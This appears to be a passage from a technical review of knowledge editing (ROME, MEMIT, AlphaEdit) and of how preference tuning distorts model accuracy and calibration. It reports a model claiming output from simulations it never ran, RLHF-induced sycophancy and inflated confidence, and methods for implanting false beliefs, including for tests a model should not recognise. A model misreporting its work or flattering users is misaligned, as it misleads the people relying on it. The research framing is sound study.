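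Suppose a person could have attended one of four schools, which appear in the corpus 9, 1, 0 and 0 times. The probability that the person attended the second school is (1 + 1) / (4 + 10), or 14%. The Bayesian model treats an edit to the second school as 1,000 new observations of that school, which raises the probability to (1 + 1,001) / (4 + 1,010), or 98.8%.

The change should then pass to the person's occupation. The Bayesian model takes the share of each school's former students who have a given occupation, weights it by the probability that the person attended that school, and adds up the results:

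p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school | person)

The occupation shares in this table are invented to show the effect.

| School | Probability before | Probability after | Share who are architects | Share who are politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10/14 | 10/1,014 | 70% | 10% |
| B | 2/14 | 1,002/1,014 | 10% | 80% |
| C | 1/14 | 1/1,014 | 20% | 20% |
| D | 1/14 | 1/1,014 | 20% | 20% |

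Before the edit, the probability that the person is an architect is 54%, and the probability that they are a politician is 21%. After the edit, these probabilities are 11% and 79%. A rational agent that accepts the new school should therefore change its best guess about the person's job from architect to politician, but not become certain.

The number of observations, 1,000, is arbitrary, and a different number gives a different target. For their reported results, Hase and colleagues used the smallest number that raises the new claim to at least 95%. In this example, that number is 226, because (2 + 226) / (14 + 226) = 0.95.

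### What the edits changed

The researchers edited the language model with LoRA at rank 1, the smallest possible, using 40 training steps to raise the probability of the new object after the subject and relation. The edit contradicted the corpus in some of the 5,000 test cases and reinforced it in others.

The language model reached 100% accuracy on the edited sentences, and its answers about other subjects hardly changed. But on dependent questions where the Bayesian model's answer changed, the language model's accuracy fell from 97% to 1%. Its mean error, the average distance between its probability and the Bayesian one, rose from 0.34 to 0.59. In one case, the edit moved a woman named Grace Stone Coates to San Salvador University. In this world, that should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model did not make the inference.

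A model that keeps giving the old occupation scores zero because the right answer has changed, so the fall to 1% need not mean that the edits damaged anything. Across all the edits, accuracy on dependent facts fell only from 93% to 76%, because the old answer was often still right. Reporting only this average would make the edits look much better than they were.

The language model also did not label the edited sentences "true." Hase and colleagues compared the probability it assigned to the new object with the probability it assigned to the word "true" after the complete sentence. A coherent agent would assign both the same probability. The average gap was 0.40 before the edits and rose to 0.52 after them.

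Even the success on edited sentences had little to do with weighing evidence. The remaining error on these sentences averaged 0.05, as we would expect if training pushed the probability to nearly 100% when the target was about 95%.

Edits that corrected the model's own mistakes worked much better. They raised accuracy from 0 to 100% on facts the model had failed to learn in pretraining, while accuracy on the dependent facts fell only from 100% to 97%. But this test was easier, because the dependent answers were already right and only had to stay the same. A developer who fixes an isolated mistake may have the same advantage, but one who updates a fact because the world has changed usually doesn't, because the model's related beliefs fit the old fact.

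### Limits of the small model

The model was tiny, at 83 million parameters, and never learned what the logical words mean. Before any edit, the sum of its probabilities for a sentence and its negation differed from 1 by an average of 0.22. Its failure to call an edited sentence "true" is therefore weak evidence about a model that understands the word. The study also used only one editing method, trained on one phrasing, in an artificial language that has no paraphrases.

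The Bayesian target is also open to question. Its formula treats a person's occupation as depending only on their school. The corpus also contains sentences stating the person's occupation, but the formula counts them only towards the school's totals. Someone who had read those sentences could reasonably keep believing them and conclude that a school known for politicians had also educated a film producer. The language model could memorise each occupation separately, so it may never have learned that occupation depends on school. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models would be defensible.

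These limits affect the exact figures more than the main finding, since edits to ordinary pretrained models also fail to spread to related facts, as *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) notes. Results from the small model don't show whether a more capable model would revise its beliefs rationally if allowed to.

### Larger models revise better in context

Recent work on larger models mostly tests how they respond to evidence in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared each model's updates with the updates its own probabilities implied. If a model assigns the remark "I prefer reading social observers" a higher probability when the speaker is a fan of Jane Austen than when the speaker is a fan of Shakespeare, the remark should multiply the model's odds in favour of Austen by the ratio of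 those two probabilities. The correlation between expected and actual shifts rose from 0.48 in a small GPT-2 to 0.74 in a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters.

However, all the models updated too little. In that Qwen model, evidence that should multiply the odds by 100 multiplied them by about 9 on average. Correlation doesn't show this shortfall because it measures whether the shifts line up, not whether they are large enough. The study tested only pretrained models without assistant training, and they answered directly.

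Language models update their beliefs much more accurately when they can reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins and gave models a prior, the exact probabilities of every measurement and a series of results. Models that answered immediately were far from the correct posterior. Three recent open models came very close to it when they could reason first and the problem had an exact solution. On a harder version with no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had not run. Once it could execute Python code, it ran the simulations and approximated the answer well.

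The same study found that when researchers asked about related future events in separate chats, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. When they asked the same questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B failed in only one of 30 scenarios. Much of the coherence seems to come from text that the model can reread. The results from separate chats matter more for editing, because an edit to the weights has to work in conversations where the model has no earlier answers to compare.

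In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model keeps track of how much evidence supports a belief. They gave models 64 coin tosses, either as a full record or as a summary of the counts, followed by 16 new tosses. A Bayesian observer treats the record and the summary alike. After 32 heads in 64 tosses, it gives heads a 50% probability, and after 16 more tosses with only four heads, it lowers that to 45%. An observer that gave its initial 50% estimate the weight of only nine tosses would drop to 35%. The size of the shift therefore shows how many tosses the old belief counts for.

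Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave 64 tosses the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when the evidence was a record, and between 9 and 151 when it was a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote out the counts, they gave the tosses a weight between 58 and 67 in either form. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64, though the researchers could not switch off Opus 5.5's reasoning step.

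Li and colleagues also set beliefs without any evidence, by adding a vector to the model's activations. In two models with 8 billion parameters, this produced the intended prediction, but 16 new tosses removed at least three-quarters of the effect. A neutral passage of the same length left the effect in place. A 27-billion-parameter model held the inserted belief about as firmly as one it had formed from tosses. The researchers did not test weight edits or fine-tuning. If edited facts behave like the inserted beliefs in the two smaller models, an edit could produce the intended answer to every direct question and still be undone by the first document that contradicts it.

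Editing may also harm a model's ability to weigh evidence. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026) reports that a long series of edits changes how a model balances its memory against an outside document, even on unedited facts.

Capable models are better at working out a claim's consequences in text than at storing them in their weights, so one remedy is to have the model work them out before the edit. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes such a method, tested on Llama 2 7B. The model generates statements that follow from a new claim or contradict it, discards those that don't fit, and trains on the rest. For instance, from the false claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom, it can derive that country music and the steam train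 come from the same country. Versions of the method that start from supplied claims improved accuracy by 3 to 26% across three benchmarks.

This method adds the consequences that a bare edit leaves out, so it comes closer to the closed set of beliefs that AGM assumes. It doesn't yet handle degrees of belief, because its basic version marks each statement as true or false. It would either add the conclusion that the person in the earlier example is 79% likely to be a politician to the training data as a certainty, or leave it out.

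## Editing single facts directly in the weights

Direct weight editing replaces most of the training with a calculation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". An edit replaces only the object, for example with "Paris".

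### Where a model looks up a fact

Current language models are transformers, which keep a vector of numbers, the hidden state, for each token of the text. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to the hidden state, and a feed-forward network then adds an output it computes for each token separately. The feed-forward network has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a vector k, and the second, W, turns k into the output v = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which k is a key that identifies the subject and v is a value that holds the stored information about that subject.

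Causal tracing is a method for finding the layers that recall a fact. Researchers run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they leave the prompt unaltered and record every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, so the model usually stops predicting "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore one hidden state from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried information the model needed.

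Meng and colleagues traced how GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls 1,000 facts. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one original hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6, so their editing method, ROME, changes a feed-forward network in the middle layers.

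When researchers tried ROME edits at every layer, the edits carried over to new wordings best around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest effect on recall. But they also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. If so, an edit could succeed at a layer that never held the original fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined whether tracing is a good guide to where to edit. In the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, ROME edits layer 6 by default, a choice based on averaged tracing results. The paper's subtitle reports "surprising differences" between localising a fact and editing it. ROME's success is therefore weak evidence about where a model stores its facts.

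### How ROME computes the change

ROME first computes a key, k\*, for the subject by running the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random passages and averaging the resulting vectors. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris" when v\* replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", to preserve the model's information about what the Space Needle is.

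So far no weights have changed. The last step looks for an edited matrix Ŵ that returns the new value exactly while disturbing the stored keys K and values V as little as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

This problem has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The difference v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value the editor wants and the one the layer now returns. The matrix C = KKᵀ measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column times a row gives a matrix of rank 1, the same form as the smallest possible LoRA update. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the trace this form leaves to identify the edited layer.

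An example with two numbers per vector shows what C does. In each value, the first number represents Seattle and the second represents Paris. W has the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0), and the Space Needle's key, k\*, is (1, 1). The layer therefore returns (1, 0), which means Seattle, and the edit should make it return (0, 1), which means Paris. If ordinary text uses the first key direction nine times as heavily as the second, C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* is (1/9, 1), Λ is (−0.9, 0.9), and the edited matrix has the rows (0.4, −0.4) and (0.1, 0.9).

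| Key | Value before | Value after ROME | Value after an edit that ignores C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the Space Needle | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0), common in ordinary text | (0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0.1) | (0, 0.5) |
| (0, 1), rare in ordinary text | (0.5, 0) | (−0.4, 0.9) | (0, 0.5) |

Including C in the formula prevents the edit from moving a landmark with the common key from Seattle to Paris along with the Space Needle. ROME instead shifts the damage to rare keys, where a single edit is unlikely to cause noticeable errors.

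### Many facts at once

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extends ROME to large batches. Its method, MEMIT, puts the new keys and values side by side in matrices K₁ and V₁ and computes

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to W, and C₀ is C multiplied by a constant λ. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that λ sets how strongly the update protects old associations relative to new ones. MEMIT doesn't force the layer to return the new values exactly. In the toy example, with C₀ equal to C, it would close only 53% of the gap between Seattle and Paris. Giving the old associations a tenth of the weight would raise that to 92%, but would also alter them more. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. Its developers report that it handles about 100 times as many edits as other approaches.

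AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed, tries to remove this trade-off. It multiplies the update by a projection matrix P, which deletes every part that would act on the keys K₀ of knowledge the editor wants to keep. Since ΔPK₀ = 0,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer returns exactly the old values for those keys. If no other key in the toy example used the second direction, AlphaEdit could change only the second column of W. Ignoring a small term that limits the size of the update, the new rows would be (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1). The Space Needle would move to Paris, and the key (1, 0) would still return (0.5, 0).

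Real keys rarely leave a direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much those facts use it, is at most 0.01. The guarantee is therefore approximate and covers only keys that resemble the sample. For long series of edits, Fang and colleagues add a term that penalises changes to earlier edits.

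### Editors that learn to edit

Before ROME, researchers had built editors by training a second network, called a hypernetwork, on many sample edits. For each edit, the hypernetwork takes the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would follow and turns it into a weight change. It is trained to make changes that produce the new answer, carry over to paraphrases and leave other answers alone. MEND, from 2021, works on the gradient in factored form instead of as a full matrix, which keeps the computation small enough for models the size of GPT-J.

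ROME relies on a theory of where a model stores facts. A learned editor is instead trained on sample edits, so it may fail on edits unlike them. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, trained such an editor on single edits to a small question-answering model. It succeeded on 94% of single edits, but on only 0.1% when they made ten edits in a row before testing. Training the editor on runs of ten raised that to 88%, slightly better than the 83% that ordinary gradient descent achieved.

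### What the usual scores measure

Most studies report three scores on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues compiled:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one.
- The paraphrase score, which many papers call generalisation, applies the same test to reworded prompts.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects, such as other Seattle landmarks, for which the model still gives the old object the higher probability.

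The GPT-2 XL scores below come from Meng and colleagues, who tested each edit separately. The Llama 3 scores come from Fang and colleagues, who made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and then tested them all.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
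| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

Efficacy alone hardly distinguishes the methods on GPT-2 XL. A version of MEND trained on CounterFact reached 97.0 on paraphrases but only 5.5 on specificity, so it also gave the new answer for nearly every neighbour. AlphaEdit did far better than MEMIT on Llama 3, but on GPT-J MEMIT already had an efficacy of 98.6, and AlphaEdit improved mainly on specificity. Despite its guarantee, AlphaEdit still lost more than 20 points of specificity on Llama 3.

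A model can score well on all three measures without its belief having changed. Efficacy compares the probabilities of only two answers, so an edit passes if "Paris" has a probability of 2% and "Seattle" 1%, even though the model would almost always write something else. The prompts also test the fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

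Free text from edited models gives mixed evidence about how well editing works. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he worked with the physician Joseph Lister, which goes beyond repeating the edited word. It also wrote that he invented the first vaccine, which nothing in the edit supports. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely matched AlphaEdit's three scores after 2,000 edits, but the edited models wrote incoherent text. The scores didn't reflect this incoherence, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused it.

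### Consequences of an edit

Two benchmarks from 2023 test whether a model's related answers are correct after an edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced one of them, RippleEdits. If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should also give its country as France, and its answer should be the same when a question uses another name for the tower. The height it gives should not change. The methods tested often failed to make such related changes.

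*MQuAKE* (2023) uses questions that chain several facts, such as "Who is the mayor of the city where the Space Needle stands?" According to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), the main subset has 1,000 cases each of two, three and four steps, with each question worded three ways. A second subset has 1,868 cases based on real changes in the world, such as a new head of state. On these real changes, GPT-J recalled the edited facts almost perfectly with every method except fine-tuning, but its accuracy on the chained questions fell well below the unedited model's. Accuracy dropped further when the researchers made hundreds or thousands of edits at once.

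ROME attaches the new value to a key that the model forms when it processes the words "Space Needle". A question about "the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair in Seattle" doesn't contain those words, and the model may identify the tower only in later layers, after the edited one. That may be why the edit doesn't affect the answer. It would also explain why *MQuAKE* found that edited models did much better when they reasoned step by step. Once the model has written "Space Needle", it processes those words from the first layer onwards, and they trigger the edit.

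Later papers disagree about which consequences of an edit are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on two-step questions, whereas *ChainEdit* describes logical generalisation (facts that follow by a rule) as the most difficult. An edit that scores well on the three usual metrics may still leave related answers unchanged. Slocum and colleagues later found that facts implanted with AlphaEdit were shallow.

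### Realistic questions

Many tests also make it unrealistically easy to produce the new answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering datasets. They edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly, starting from the original model each time. Six methods corrected 38.5% of Llama 2 7B's errors on average, compared with the roughly 96% that editing papers usually report. Plain fine-tuning corrected 61%, ROME 59% and MEMIT 55%, while GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, corrected 1%.

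Earlier tests were flawed mainly because they gave the model part of the answer. For example, Grete Stern's husband was Horacio Coppola. With "teacher forcing", the researcher supplies "Horacio" regardless of what the model wrote, then checks whether the model continues with "Coppola". The usual tests also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hides anything the model adds. One edited model correctly gave April 1st as the date when April Fools' Day ends at noon, but then added that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd".

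Yang and colleagues varied the test conditions on 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B. ROME scored 98.5% on the usual test. Adding ordinary task instructions to the prompt reduced the score to 93.0%, and making the model continue from its own words reduced it to 85.1%. The score was 78.3% when another language model judged whether the whole answer was right, instead of matching tokens being counted, and 55.6% when the model could write until it stopped by itself.

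The last drop in the score includes two kinds of failure. Some outputs repeat "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, which shows that the model has learned the answer but not when to stop. A better-trained assistant might stop. It is more serious when a model gives the right date and then contradicts it, because the model doesn't hold the new claim consistently. The final score counts both as failures, so it may slightly understate how often edits change what the model takes to be true.

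### Long runs of edits

Maintaining a model would require repeated edits, and the small disturbances they cause add up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports tests in which GPT-J was edited one fact after another. With both ROME and MEMIT, specificity fell steadily as edits accumulated, and the model lost facts that earlier edits had inserted. ROME lost almost three times as many of these facts as MEMIT. The paper also describes a sudden collapse. ROME's efficacy stays at 100% until that point, so a developer who monitored only new edits would see no problem until the model failed.

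In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, most methods were nearly useless after 1,000 successive edits. Plain fine-tuning still answered 40.5% of the edited questions correctly, while the other methods averaged 9.3%. But fine-tuning preserved only 7%, 20% and 0.4% of the answers to unrelated questions on the three models tested. GRACE preserved all of them but gave the new answer only about 2% of the time. MEMIT worked best when all the edits were made in one batch, but no method or batch size tested on Llama 3 8B exceeded 30% accuracy on the edited questions after 1,000 edits.

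AlphaEdit was designed for this problem, and Fang and colleagues showed that it could make thousands of edits without a collapse. Suresh and Hariharan extended the test to 10,000:

| Model | Efficacy after 2,000 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

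Efficacy compares two answers, so a broken model would score near 50% by chance. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the edits use up the free directions. That fits the first two models but not GPT-J, which should have had even fewer left after 10,000 edits. They leave open whether its recovery is real or an error in the test. Other evidence supports a limit, at least for Llama 3 8B. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits, and its ability to tell which requests to refuse declined sharply after about 5,000. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that existing methods begin to fail on this model after about 5,000 edits in a run of 20,000.

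How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's design. Its efficacy was 99.8 on Qwen 2.5 3B, but only 45 on Gemma 2 2B and 49 on Phi-3. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward network before adding it to the hidden state. The researchers think this breaks the method's assumption that the layer's output reaches the hidden state unaltered.

Newer methods also address the accumulation. HiEdit trains one network to choose which layers to edit for each fact and another to compute the change. *LOKI* (2026) still edits in free directions but avoids extra memory and parameters. Any such method would need to pass the realistic test after thousands of edits, because AlphaEdit's near-perfect efficacy after 2,000 edits didn't predict its scores after 5,000.

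### Correcting mistakes and implanting falsehoods

In a 2021 study, Hase and colleagues used a learned editor on a small model to change an answer either to the correct one or to an alternative from the model's own list of likely answers. Correction succeeded 94.5% of the time and the switch to an alternative 97.4%, a statistically reliable difference. The study is the usual source for the claim that falsehoods are easier to inject than mistakes are to correct, but the model already rated the alternatives as likely, which could explain the entire gap.

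In the same study, the model's wrong beliefs were less stable than its correct ones. On one dataset, it gave matching answers to two wordings of a question 92% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Edits to other facts left 96% of its right answers unchanged but only 75% of its wrong ones. The wrong answers that changed mostly became other wrong answers, so an editor had to supply the correct one.

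The results of Yang and colleagues also fit the original claim, although they didn't set out to test it. Under realistic conditions, ROME succeeded on 84 to 88% of CounterFact's falsehoods across three models and on 56 to 69% of QAEdit's corrections. Plausibility is a less likely explanation here, because CounterFact deliberately uses falsehoods to which models assign low probability. But its 21,919 statements share only 749 objects, many of them presumably familiar, such as Paris or medicine. QAEdit's answers are more varied, and unfamiliar names may be harder for a model to produce. A fair comparison would match corrections and falsehoods for initial probability and kind of answer, which neither study did. The results so far are consistent with the suspicion that scores on implanted falsehoods overstate how well an editor fixes mistakes, but they don't show that corrections are harder to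 implant because they are true.

### Keeping the new fact outside the weights

A developer who only needs correct answers can use retrieval instead of changing the weights. A program searches a store of documents for text relevant to the user's question and adds it to the prompt. The developer can update or delete a document at any time, the model can cite it, and thousands of changes don't damage the model's other knowledge. On RippleEdits, a simple method that put the new fact in the prompt also did better than the methods that changed the weights.

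Retrieval works only if the search finds the right document. A question about the Space Needle will probably turn up a note about its new location, but a request to plan a week of sightseeing in Seattle might not. Hase and colleagues argued in 2021 that without a change to the weights, the new fact doesn't affect the model's response to every other relevant input.

The model's stored knowledge can also conflict with the retrieved text. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) proposes LightEdit, a method that retrieves the new fact and lowers the probability of the old answer as the model generates its response. The second step suggests that models don't always follow the text in the prompt.

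Retrieval is also of little use in safety experiments that need a model to believe it isn't being tested, because the model can recognise a claim in its prompt as something it has been told.

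## What preference tuning does to accuracy and confidence

Preference tuning trains a model on judgements, by people or programs, about which of two answers is better or whether an answer is right, whereas direct weight editing starts from a fact that a developer wants to change. Nearly every deployed assistant has gone through some version of preference tuning, so it affects factual answers on every subject, including many that the developers never considered.

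### How a reward changes an answer

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how RLHF usually works. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then have the SFT model write pairs of answers, ask people which answer in each pair they prefer, and train a separate reward model to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

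1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

so equal scores mean an even split. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. If nothing held the model back, it could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ SFT model)

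The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving them. This objective has an exact optimum:

new probability = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1.

The result is easy to check for a question with only two possible answers, one true and one false. Let p be the new probability of the false answer, p₀ its old probability, and g the amount by which its reward exceeds the true answer's. Apart from a constant, the objective is

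pg − β[p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

Setting its slope to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp(g/β)

Suppose the SFT model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the true answer, that cakes bake at 350°F, and 0.05 to the false answer, 450°F. If the reward model gives the false answer a score 3β higher, preference tuning multiplies that answer's odds by e³, or about 20, raising them from 5 to 95 to about 1.06 to 1. The true answer's probability falls to about 0.49, and the false answer's rises to about 0.51.

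A gap of 3β can reflect a weak preference. If β is 0.1, the gap is 0.3, which corresponds to raters choosing the false answer 57% of the time. Raters who are wrong only slightly more often than they are right could therefore bring the model's odds of stating a well-known fact correctly down to even, although real training usually stops short of the optimum.

DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the solution so that an answer's reward is β log(new probability / old probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared, which leaves a loss that developers can minimise directly:

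−log σ(β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)))

Here w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, π and π₀ are the new and old models' probabilities, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model ranks the rejected answer higher. The cake calculation also holds for DPO.

### Whether the belief changes too

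The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with exp(g/β) in place of the likelihood ratio. A Bayesian reasoner would shift this far only after seeing evidence twenty times more probable if bakers used 450°F than if they didn't. The reward reflects what raters preferred and contains no such evidence. The shift would be the same if they had chosen "450°F" because of how the answer was worded.

Under the working definition of belief, the model's belief has changed only if it also uses 450°F in other tasks. The objective gives no reason to expect this, because if all the possible answers to a prompt earn the same reward, their probabilities stay unchanged. A model at the optimum could therefore tell half its users 450°F and still write 350°F into the oven's code. A real network uses the same weights for both tasks, so some of the change will probably carry over, but the objective doesn't determine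 how much.

Rafailov and colleagues intended preference tuning to separate what a model knows from what it asserts. For example, they want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people share, without asserting it in half of its answers on the subject. Preference tuning is supposed to select among the things a model can already say, so it can also suppress a truth if raters dislike it.

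Sycophancy is an example of this selection. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which RLHF made models adjust their confidence to agree with the user. When a model endorses a claim for one user and doubts it for the next, only the prompt has changed and the weights are the same, so the model hasn't revised a belief in between.

Token probabilities are therefore harder to interpret after tuning. In the cake example, the 0.49 came from a model that gave the correct answer a high probability before tuning and a reward that pushed that probability down. A model with no information about baking temperatures, tuned with a reward that was nearly the same for every answer, could produce the same number. Anyone who reads 0.49 as a degree of belief would treat the two models as equally uncertain.

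### Why confidence outruns accuracy

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities because its loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning a model scores best on average when it assigns each outcome its true probability. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have had no training after pretraining, are well calibrated about the meaning of their answers when they don't reason step by step first. This holds even for models with a billion parameters or fewer.

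Rewards can spoil this calibration even when they favour correct answers. Take a set of questions with two plausible answers each, where the model gives one answer a probability of 70% and that answer is right 70% of the time. Suppose the reward model has no extra information and scores that answer 2β higher than the other. Its probability rises to 94.5%, but it is still right only 70% of the time. If the model samples its answers, its accuracy rises from 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) to 68%, even though it has learned nothing about the subject.

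OpenAI observed this combination in GPT-4, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* cites the company's technical report for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. That model dates from 2023, but the problem has persisted. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and tuned versions of six open models on the multiple-choice test MMLU. They measured the expected calibration error over all four options of each question. These are the results for the larger model in each family:

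| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 points | 10.9 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 points | 24.5 points |

The worst case was Gemma 3 4B, whose error rose from 6 to 42 points while its accuracy rose by nearly nine points. On average, tuning added 13 points to the error, and putting the question in a chat format added fewer than three more.

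These tuned models went through several kinds of training, so we can't tell from the comparison which kind was responsible. *Trained on Tokens* compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The version trained with both SFT and DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base version and the version with SFT alone were better calibrated. Unlike DPO, SFT uses a proper scoring rule.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on identical data using different methods. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, whereas reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. In the classification tasks, DPO used the right label as the preferred answer and a random wrong label as the rejected one, so training never favored a false answer. But when the same answer is always preferred, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two probabilities widens. No finite gap minimizes the loss, so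 training pushes the model towards certainty however hard the question is.

SFT can also harm calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as primary causes of miscalibration. Examples written in a uniformly confident style could cause miscalibration even under a proper loss, because the model would learn to reproduce the style.

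Reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model only for reaching the right final answer, has a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematical problems and tested it on problems from a 2024 competition. Accuracy and average confidence both increased, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

All of these are open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Companies generally don't release base versions of the leading commercial models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them.

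### Rewards for sounding sure

Preference tuning also affects the confidence a model states. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering. Models with SFT alone gave a wide range of ratings, but versions also trained with RLHF or DPO mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale.

To find out why, Leng and colleagues tested the reward models. They took pairs of identical answers, added a random confidence rating between 7 and 10 to one copy and between 0 and 3 to the other, and compared the scores. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. According to the formula for the optimum, such a bonus multiplies the odds of a confident rating by the same factor on every question, including those the model gets wrong, so the model can learn to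 report higher confidence even if its underlying confidence has not increased.

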